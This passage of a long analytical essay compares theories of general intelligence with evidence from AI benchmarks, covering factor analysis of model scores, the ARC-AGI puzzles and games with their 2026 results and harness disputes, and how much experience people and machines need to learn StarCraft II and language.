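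The correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of abilities each uses. Here it is 250 ÷ √(500 × 500), or 0.5. If the tests use fractions *p* and *q* of *N* abilities, they have about *pqN* in common, and the expected correlation is *pqN* ÷ √(*pN* × *qN*), or √(*pq*). A test that uses 80% of the abilities and one that uses 20% would correlate at about 0.4.

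Spearman's check can't rule this out, because the square root of each test's share behaves exactly like a loading on *g*, so the products come out equal here too. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but describe the brain in radically different ways. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) raises the possibility of a test that doesn't rely on correlations. If only *g* links the tests, people's expected scores must all lie along one line, but they needn't if the tests draw on thousands of separate abilities.

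Raymond Cattell, a former pupil of Spearman's, remembered feeling "something near panic" when he saw Thomson's result. Tredoux (2025) thinks Cattell needn't have worried, because Thomson had only cut general ability into pieces, each of which can contribute to any test. Tredoux also objects that the model simply assumes how much of the mind each test needs, and doesn't explain how hundreds of abilities could work together on a problem whose later steps depend on the earlier ones.

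The complaint about coordination seems worth pressing, since a collection of abilities isn't yet a mind. The claim that the abilities together amount to *g* is less convincing. Improving one of Thomson's 1,000 abilities would barely change anyone's scores, and two people with the same total could be good at quite different things. An engineer copying such a mind would have to build a great many parts, much as the coverage view suggests. If Spearman was right that *g* has a single cause, the engineer could look for one thing to improve.

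### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the mutualism model, in which abilities help one another grow, unlike Thomson's small abilities, which have no effect on one another. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow a mathematics lesson, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Abilities may therefore come to correlate even if they start out unrelated.

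A simplified version with two abilities shows how this works. Suppose that a child's reading grows until it reaches its own limit plus a quarter of the child's level in arithmetic, and that arithmetic depends on reading in the same way. A child whose own limits are 100 for reading and 60 for arithmetic will end up at about 123 and 91. In a large group of children whose two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels will correlate at 2 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47, which is close to the average for real tests, even though the calculation includes no general ability.

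This theory is probably the closest of the psychological theories to the emergence view, because in it, acquiring one skill makes others easier to acquire. It also predicts that the correlations start weak and strengthen as children grow up, which researchers can check by following them over time.

Cattell's own answer was his investment theory, which holds that people use their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, to acquire knowledge and skills, which become crystallized intelligence. How much they acquire also depends on their schooling, their interests and the time they put in. The theory explains why vocabulary scores correlate with puzzle scores even though defining a word doesn't require solving a puzzle. People who are good at puzzles had an advantage years earlier, when they were learning the words. It also explains how an experienced lawyer can become slower at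 new puzzles in middle age and still know more law every year.

Investment theory fits the learning view, since it holds that the ability to solve new problems comes first and skills follow from it. Language models seem to have developed in roughly the reverse order. They gained an enormous amount of knowledge in pretraining, and their ability to solve new problems grew out of that knowledge or came with later training. So even if Cattell was right about people, other orders may be possible.

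### Whether intelligence tests measure learning

If general intelligence is the ability to learn, people with high test scores should improve faster with practice. Herbert Woodrow, who had once defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity, reviewed the relevant experiments in 1946. People had practised simple tasks over a long period, and their gains on one task were only weakly related to their intelligence scores or to their gains on other tasks. Woodrow concluded that intelligence was not the same as the ability to learn, and that there was no single ability to learn.

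Gains are hard to measure, so this is weaker evidence against the learning view than it seems. A gain is the difference between two scores, and luck affects both. Suppose the tests before and after practice each have a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. If the scores vary equally before and after, the reliability of the gains is (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Half of the variation in gains would be noise, which would hide much of any link with intelligence. People who start with high scores may also have less room to improve.

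George Ferguson argued instead, in articles from 1954 and 1956, that what psychologists call abilities are the results of learning. People practise reading or arithmetic for so many years that their level becomes stable, and these overlearned skills then transfer to new tasks. A trainee who reads well, for example, learns more from the instructions, though other skills may matter more once she has understood them. On this account, scores on different tests correlate because skills transfer, and a person's ability to learn something new consists largely of what she has already learned.

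Ferguson's theory makes the coverage view and the learning view seem less opposed, and it anticipates the emergence view by several decades. It leaves open how far skills transfer, which is the most important question for the emergence view. It must also be incomplete, because a newborn has to learn her first skills without any earlier ones to draw on.

### How similar people's learning rates are

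In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues took up the question with far more data than Woodrow had. They analysed 1.3 million attempts at tasks by nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, in 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The software recorded whether each student got each task right on the first try. For each student, the researchers fitted a straight line to the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The line's starting height represented the student's initial knowledge, and its slope represented her learning rate.

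*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. A typical student began at about 65% correct and needed about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80%. Students at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts, while those at the 75th needed about four. For students at the same percentiles of learning rate, the figures were eight and seven. Koedinger and colleagues called this similarity in learning rates an "astonishing regularity".

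In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) found the same pattern among more than 15,000 users of their company's mathematics software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which covers more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course, likewise reports that weak preparation in mathematics lowered students' starting point but hardly changed how fast they learned.

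In *Critique of Paper*, Justin Skycak, a teacher, objects that the method counts some of what students learned as initial knowledge, because they had usually read a text or listened to a lecture before they began to practise. He compares a student who starts at 75% and takes three or four questions to reach 80% with one who starts at 55% and takes 13. Their learning rates are about 0.08 and 0.09 log-odds per question, so the second student appears to learn slightly faster. But if neither knew anything about the topic before the lecture, the first learned faster.

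One replication partly meets this objection. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, used data from their company's app, which starts with questions instead of a lesson. Among 7,161 students, those at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate needed about 8.3 and 7.0 attempts to reach 80%, while those at the same percentiles of initial knowledge needed about 12.2 and 2.8. However, the app can turn students' own course notes into exercises, so many students had presumably studied the material beforehand.

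Lee and colleagues found a more serious problem, which was that some students had practised a skill only a few times and others hundreds of times. Most people's progress slows as they practise, so a straight line fitted to hundreds of attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first few. When Lee and colleagues used only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across the 20 datasets they could use. The spread in initial knowledge hardly changed.

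They also fitted the model separately to short and long runs of practice. In the short runs from one college language tutor, the average learning rate was 0.109 and the standard deviation was 0.104. A student one standard deviation below the average would barely improve, while a student one standard deviation above it would improve about twice as fast as the average student. Short runs aren't a fair sample either, because many tutoring programs let students move on once they have mastered a skill. Still, the model's results differed greatly depending on which attempts were included, and the replications wouldn't reveal this because they used much the same model.

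I am fairly confident that students differ a great deal in what they know when they start practising, but much less confident that they learn at nearly the same rate. All of these students had well-designed exercises with immediate feedback. The learning view is more about how people manage when nobody has arranged the practice for them, and these data provide little evidence about that.

### Factor analysis of AI models

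The same statistics work on language models if we treat each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac tested 591 models this way, using 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, though size helped less above about ten billion weights.

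If we define general intelligence by these correlations, as Ilić and Gignac are inclined to, language models had it by early 2024, including those that scored poorly. But they called their factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. Gignac has defined intelligence in terms of novel tasks, and it is hard to say which tasks are novel to a system trained on much of the internet. None of the tests was spatial, which may have made the factor look stronger than it was.

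They had also expected to find four narrower groups of abilities, including fluid reasoning, but the scores didn't fit those groups. One of the three tests they classed as fluid reasoning, which involves giving the most likely continuation of a short scene, correlated at 0.95 with a test they classed as reading, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two. So a test may belong to a different group of abilities in a model than in a person. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single factor with an earlier analysis by other researchers that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

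*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar general factor in a collection of newer and harder tests. This factor captured about half the variation in scores. The next largest factor separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. Relative to their overall level, the Claude models of the time were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

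Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. The benchmark scores would look about the same in both. The Claude models slightly favour the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

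Comparing models from different years also makes the correlations look stronger. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a collection of old and new models will show high correlations whatever the cause. Krakauer tried to correct for this using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variation, and it still explained 77% after he removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicted. The steady improvement of AI therefore explains only part of the correlation. At any given date, though, some companies have more money and better researchers than others, which could raise all of their models' scores together.

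Models then seem to have become more specialised, which is what Krakauer's title refers to. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is at most weak evidence of specialisation.

He also found that most of the correlations turned negative once he removed the general component, averaging −0.24, and he took this as evidence of specialised abilities underneath. The average is not good evidence of that, because all five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the component. Removing it therefore forces what remains of each model's scores to add up to roughly zero, which with five benchmarks produces an average correlation of about −0.25 by itself. Competition mathematics and graduate-level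 science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, and this may be more informative.

### Differences between test-takers and the workings of one

A general factor describes how test-takers differ, which can be a poor guide to how any one person's mind works. Suppose a magazine scores a hundred cars on their brakes, seats and sound systems. Expensive cars will tend to do better on all three, so a factor analysis will find a strong general factor, even though the brakes, seats and sound system work separately. The scores correlate because of the manufacturers' budgets, which is roughly what Epoch AI means by a contingent world.

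A general ability can also exist without showing up in a factor analysis. If everyone learned at the same rate, learning rate would explain none of the differences between their scores, even though they couldn't have acquired any skill without being able to learn. The ability that makes people's intelligence general might be one that nearly everybody has, in which case we would learn little about it from intelligence tests. The case for the learning view is therefore stronger than Woodrow's results suggest, but its supporters also can't use the existence of *g* as evidence.

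*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* proposes measuring the capability and generality of one individual at a time. Capability reflects how difficult the tasks the individual can do are, and generality reflects how consistently the individual succeeds at tasks up to that difficulty. A model that proves hard theorems but fails easy puzzles would have high capability and low generality, regardless of how other models performed. The result depends on how we rank the tasks by difficulty, and a puzzle that is easy for people may not be intrinsically easy.

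To find out whether two abilities share a mechanism, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the other. Brain injuries do this by accident, as when someone loses the ability to form new memories but can still reason. With AI models, researchers can do it deliberately and repeatedly by training copies of the same model on different skills. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, a model's other abilities rose or fell as it practised mathematics, depending on the training method. Correlations between finished models would not have revealed this.

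## How well models learn unfamiliar games and puzzles

It is hard to tell from a finished model's scores how it learned to achieve them. Researchers can measure learning directly by giving a system a task it has never seen and tracking how much experience it needs to become good at it. The main attempt is the ARC-AGI series of puzzles and games, which follows Chollet's definition of intelligence. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the third version in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%, but by November one had scored 100%.

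### From coloured grids to games

In one of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second grid is the same except that some of the black cells have turned yellow. Most people soon notice that the yellow cells are the ones the green lines completely enclose. The examples also show that a loop counts as closed even if its cells touch only at their corners, but if it has a gap, the cells inside stay black. The solver then has to colour every cell of a new grid correctly, which takes a sense of inside and outside but no schooling.

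People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle of this kind, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the whole series. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the answers to old puzzles helps little with new ones. The foundation also hides the puzzles it uses for official scores.

For years, programs solved few of these puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system briefly trains its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering. That December OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. The higher score cost roughly $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 did about as well for $12 a puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

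ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or treat a small shape as a symbol for what to do elsewhere in the grid. ARC Prize also designed the puzzles to be harder to solve by brute-force search. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as before. The winner of the 2025 competition, a team from Nvidia, solved 24% of the hidden puzzles at a cost that ARC Prize (2025) put at $0.20 per puzzle. The team trained a model with four billion weights on a large number of artificial puzzles, then on the examples in each test puzzle.

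Both earlier versions give the solver all the information it needs at the start, while ARC-AGI-3 requires it to learn by trying things. It consists of 135 small video games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In tu93, for example, the player has to discover that the screen shows a kind of maze, and later levels add guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

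Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most work differently.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, and it doesn't imply that a typical person could finish them all.

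### Scoring by actions

For each level a system completes, the foundation divides a human baseline by the number of actions the system took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level, which is the third-lowest count when four or five people finished.

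Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. In official tests, the foundation saves money by stopping a system once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. The system that needed 100 actions would have had to stop at 50.

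From the foundation's records of human play, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The average is this low partly because the scoring squares efficiency, so a player who finishes everything but takes 40% more actions than the baseline gets only 51%. The baseline also leaves out anyone who failed the level. A model that scores 60% could easily be a better player than most of the people in the study.

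The score doesn't count thinking or computation between actions, which probably makes machines look better relative to the people who set the baseline. Those testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, so they had reason to finish quickly but little reason to save key presses, and pressing a key is often the quickest way to find out what it does.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people did, but it cost about 27 times as much per game. Its best run on the 55 hidden games cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while people cost the foundation about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

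### The results of 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.5%. A system could score about the same by completing only the first level of four of the 55 games at human speed. Google's best model scored 0.4% and OpenAI's 0.2%. The next models did not beat Opus 4.6's score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 replays, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

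In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by the low score because their model had solved open problems in mathematics and could finish commercial video games. They read through its attempts and, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), attributed much of the low score to the harness.

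The foundation's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and any brief notes it had attached to them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 screens at most.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking available, and compaction summarises old material before the model's context window fills up. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

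ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, The Decoder reported. The two sides also disagreed about whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features. Both positions are reasonable, because the foundation wants to measure how well a model decides for itself what to write down, while OpenAI wants to measure how well the product works as people use it. Since September the foundation has reported scores both with and without company-specific settings, and it calls the set-up with them a provider adapter.

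In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
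| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results the foundation announced on December 4. The adapter column uses ARC Prize's *Results*, which seems to list each model's higher score. Anthropic's model leads in one column and OpenAI's in the other, so which company is ahead depends on the harness.

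News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same mistake. The title goes too far, because Astra did much better than Sol under either arrangement. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With retained reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra 99.9% on the hidden ones.

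Memory still made a large difference. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter and 35.2% in the standard harness. At that setting it has little private reasoning to lose, so much of the gap presumably comes from how well each harness preserves the earlier moves. This fits the learning view, since a player that can't remember what it tried earlier can't learn much from it, even if it chooses each move well.

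In both harnesses, what the model learns in one game doesn't carry over to the next, so the test doesn't measure whether playing fifty games would make it better at a new one.

The December results also included the foundation's annual competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. These systems are far smaller than the commercial models, so good results on the games no longer require a leading lab's computers.

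### How the systems play

Early entries relied mostly on informed trial and error. The foundation ran a preview competition on three hidden games in the summer of 2025, and the winning program, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those. This avoids many actions that have no effect, but the program never learns the goal of the game.

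The later systems rely more on testing guesses and recording the results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model from the Qwen family, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. An agent guesses a rule, takes a few actions to test it, and writes the result to a file. The files hold confirmed rules, rejected guesses, and short reusable programs. The agent can still use them after its context fills up and it has to start a new one.

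During a game, Frieder's system learns only through its context and files. It doesn't train any weights on the test games or use a separate network to decide what to explore. However, one of the submissions he selected for each track used weights from reinforcement learning, so the model had some kind of extra practice before the test. He credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

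Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game with sliding and rotating parts, it numbered each part and invented a shorthand for changing its length, so a three-move plan fit on one line. In another, it tracked the turn count, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. The foundation calls these notes symbolic models of the game.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, the maze game, it first wrote a program to navigate. It added a program for combat when guards appeared, and another to model the patrols when they began to move. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The human testers had no code or scratch pad, so this result reflects both the model and its tools. The 99.9% result came from the adapter, with only the game's own controls.

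All of this resembles what Chollet and colleagues called the refinement loop and considered the defining theme of the 2025 competition. A system proposes a solution, checks it, and revises it until it fits. It checks the solution against the examples in a grid puzzle and against the next screen in a game.

Better loops may matter less than better models. Tufa Labs also won the competition's midyear prize in June, with a small Qwen model that wrote and ran Python code while it played. The team attributes the gains to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image (ARC Prize, 2026). Tools the team had made by hand for the games hurt performance. If that is right, at least part of the progress came from general improvements rather than human ingenuity about ARC.

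The foundation found that a leading model tends either to fail to understand how a game works or to understand it and use about as many actions as a person. Before the launch, it had expected action counts to still distinguish people from machines even once machines could finish the games, because it thought an AI would need much more exploration.

### Learning or practice

On one reading, these results show that models can now learn new things as efficiently as people, at least in small worlds. The hidden games rule out the simplest kind of cheating, because developers couldn't store solutions to games they had never seen. Luck doesn't explain the results either, since on most levels a random player wins less than once in 10,000 tries. A model can hardly beat the human baseline on 96% of levels without working out each game's rules from a few moves.

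A demonstration by Ethan Mollick, cited by OpenAI, offers some support from outside the benchmark. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ends. The game is a sequel, so the model could have known a good deal about how such games work, but a person who had played the first one would have the same advantage.

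The other interpretation is that developers trained their models on this class of puzzle until little in it was new to them. Keeping the test games hidden prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on thousands of similar games. The foundation warns about this in its paper and says it will try to discount the effect of such training on its official leaderboard. But it can't inspect a company's training data, so it can discount only what it can detect.

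There is fairly good evidence that models practised for the earlier versions of ARC-AGI. The Nvidia team openly trained on artificial puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names for numbers that nobody had told it were colours. The scores are also consistent with practice. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games, and in October one of DeepSeek's models scored 78.1% and 5.81%. If high scores on the grids reflected a general ability to learn, the models should have done better on the games. The harness may explain some of the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap (92.5% and 7.8%) and memory turned out to be part of the cause, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

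Two other results show how much of a score can come from the designer's work. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game in a wider test, but stayed at 0% on another. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for the shortest set of rules that fits a puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. That score is low by current standards, but the program has no general ability to learn tasks, so the result shows how much a person can build into a program by thinking hard about one puzzle format.

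No comparable evidence has emerged that anyone trained GPT-6 on imitations of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The argument that developers targeted the benchmark rests on the obvious incentive to do so, what happened with the first two versions, and how quickly scores rose. Astra's score came a little over five months after the launch, which is enough time to generate a very large number of practice games.

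Poor perception, rather than an inability to learn, explains some of the early models' failures, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause. Khoja and Hiscott found that it explained some failures on the older puzzles, and Tufa Labs gives images some of the credit for its success. In the Duke experiment, however, the same model received the same kind of screens with and without the harness, and in one game the harness took it from complete failure to near perfection. ARC Prize concluded that perception wasn't the limiting factor. Remembering and organising what the model had seen seems to have mattered more.

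The two readings are partly compatible. DeepMind's AdA could pick up a new game in minutes, but only after billions of steps of practice. If OpenAI did train Astra on many small games, the result might be a real ability to learn that extends little further than short games on a coloured grid. Supporters of the emergence view would expect that. Chollet's formula would count all the practice as experience and lower the model's score for it, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken in the game itself. People bring prior experience too, and many of the testers had presumably been playing video games since childhood.

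The scores show that a model, given all the preparation that went into it, can learn an unfamiliar game of this type from less experience than a typical person needs. No model could do this in March 2026, and arguments that still assume models can't are out of date. It is much less certain how far the ability extends. One informative experiment would be to test a model that was finished before the games came out, this time with a proper memory. If it did well, targeted practice can't have been essential, but the case for practice would be much stronger if it still scored close to zero. A better but more expensive test would use a new format that developers first heard about on the day of the test.

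### After ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the spring of 2026 it treated the games as evidence that AI fell short of this, writing in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." When Astra passed the human baseline, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

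The two statements are consistent, though together they can look like moving the goalposts. If people can easily learn something that a machine can't, the machine doesn't meet the definition. Once it can learn that thing, that objection no longer applies, but others may. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is always a way to win, none of which is true of a hospital ward.

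The drawback of this position is that nobody can say which test would be enough. A definition that covers any skill a human can acquire will always include skills that no benchmark has tested. The foundation plans to keep making new benchmarks as long as it can find tasks that people learn more easily than machines.

ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require a new idea and can't be solved by applying known ones. In September ARC Prize had said it was looking at how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors. Counting actions works in ARC-AGI-3 because every level has a defined end that several people have already reached. It will be of limited help in measuring invention, which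 has no defined end and no one who has already reached it.

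## How much experience people and machines need to learn a skill

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts a player's actions in the game but not what the player learned beforehand. Supporters of the learning view often count that earlier training too, which makes machines look like very poor learners. They usually reduce the comparison to a single ratio, which can change a hundredfold or more depending on what they count.

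### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019. A popular argument is that AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of play to do this, while a professional needs 23 years at most, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The 23-year figure is deliberately high because it assumes 16 hours of play a day from birth to age 35.

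The 60,000-year figure is harder to trace, but it is probably the combined play of all the agents in AlphaStar's training league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an early version that beat two professionals, and says each agent played for up to 200 years. The agents trained by playing one another, and new competitors branched off from existing ones, with ID numbers running up to 600. If 600 agents averaged 100 years each, their combined play would come to 60,000 years.

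*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the later version that reached the top league. Twelve agents trained side by side for 44 days. For each agent, the system processed about 50,000 decisions a second and used each one twice, so 25,000 a second were new. An agent looked at the game about every 0.37 seconds, so its training came to roughly 1,100 years of play, or 13,000 for all twelve. This is only an estimate, and the 16,000 matches each agent had running at once would add up to about 1,900 years per agent at normal speed.

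A more typical professional might have practised eight hours a day for ten years, which is about 3.3 years of continuous play.

| What counts as AlphaStar's experience | Years of play | Ratio to 23 years | Ratio to 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, early version | up to 200 | 9 | 60 |
| One agent, later version | about 1,100 | 48 | 330 |
| All twelve agents, later version | about 13,000 | 580 | 4,000 |
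| The popular figure | 60,000 | 2,600 | 18,000 |

Comparing one agent with one person seems fairest. Each agent improved by playing the others, which is a reason to count their experience too, but a professional also improves by playing opponents who practise all day, and nobody counts their hours as part of her experience. On this comparison, the later version needed somewhere between 50 and 330 times as much play as a person, which is still a big gap, though much smaller than 2,500 times when measured against the same 23 years.

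The ratio also depends on how good the player has to be. Before the league began, the agents learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which add up to 18 years of play at about ten minutes each. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players. After 27 days in the league it was in the top 0.5%, and the remaining 17 days, nearly two fifths of the league training, raised it only to about the top 0.2%.

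The human games were essential. In a simplified experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, agents that made full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while agents trained without any reached 149. The game's own "very easy" computer opponent was rated 418.

### What people bring to a new game

People also bring prior knowledge to a new skill. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids dangers to reach a princess. Players finished it in about a minute, using some 3,000 inputs. When the researchers changed the pictures so that nothing looked like a ladder or a princess, but kept the rules the same, a new group of players took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. In further tests on a similar game, removing more of the familiar cues raised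 the time from about two minutes to more than 20.

A reinforcement learning program needed about four million inputs with either set of pictures, roughly 1,300 times as many as people needed in the normal game and 600 times as many as they needed in the disguised one. Prior knowledge explains part of the human advantage, but these disguises left a large part unexplained. The researchers couldn't take away the players' knowledge that games have goals and that pressing a key usually moves something.

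Some defenders of AI say that evolution was humanity's pretraining. Evolution took a very long time, but it could pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each is about 750 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is more than a thousand times larger. So a baby can't inherit anything like the factual knowledge that a model gets from pretraining. She more likely inherits a good way of learning and some broad expectations, such as that objects persist when she looks away. She learns most of the rest during childhood, which a fair comparison should count as experience.

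### Words heard and tokens read

The ratio of machine to human experience is much larger for language. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, say that children can acquire a language from less than 100 million words. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, refer to hundreds of trillions of tokens in pretraining. If a token is about three quarters of an English word, even 100 trillion tokens would be at least 750,000 times as many words as a child needs.

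Part of this gap is a business decision. For a given amount of computing, a particular combination of model size and amount of training text gives the lowest prediction error. According to Patel and Han, leading developers train on up to 100 times more text than that combination includes, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The amount of text used to train a model is therefore a poor guide to how much it needed.

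The child and the model also learn different things. The child learns to talk, while the model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of chemistry, law and programming. The child also gets a lot of information that isn't in words. In talks, Yann LeCun has estimated that a child's optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which adds up to roughly 115 terabytes over the 16,000 waking hours of her first four years. A hundred trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 400 terabytes, so by this measure the gap between the child and the model almost disappears. But blind children learn to talk too, so not all of that visual information should count as data for learning language.

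The BabyLM Challenge makes the comparison fairer by limiting models' training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. Much of the text is speech to children, conversation and children's stories. In one kind of test, a model sees pairs of sentences such as "The nurses on the ward are busy" and "The nurses on the ward is busy", and passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models of 2023 did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words.

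A neural network seems able to learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Learning facts takes more text, since a model trained on 100 million words can't learn the safe dose of a drug that doesn't appear in them.

However, many of these models read the same words far more often than a child hears them. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, found that how well an entry did was strongly related to how much computing it used. For 2025, the organisers limited entries to ten passes over the text. That is still more repetition than a child gets, because she may hear a favourite story ten times but not everything else that is said to her.

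### Lessons and miles

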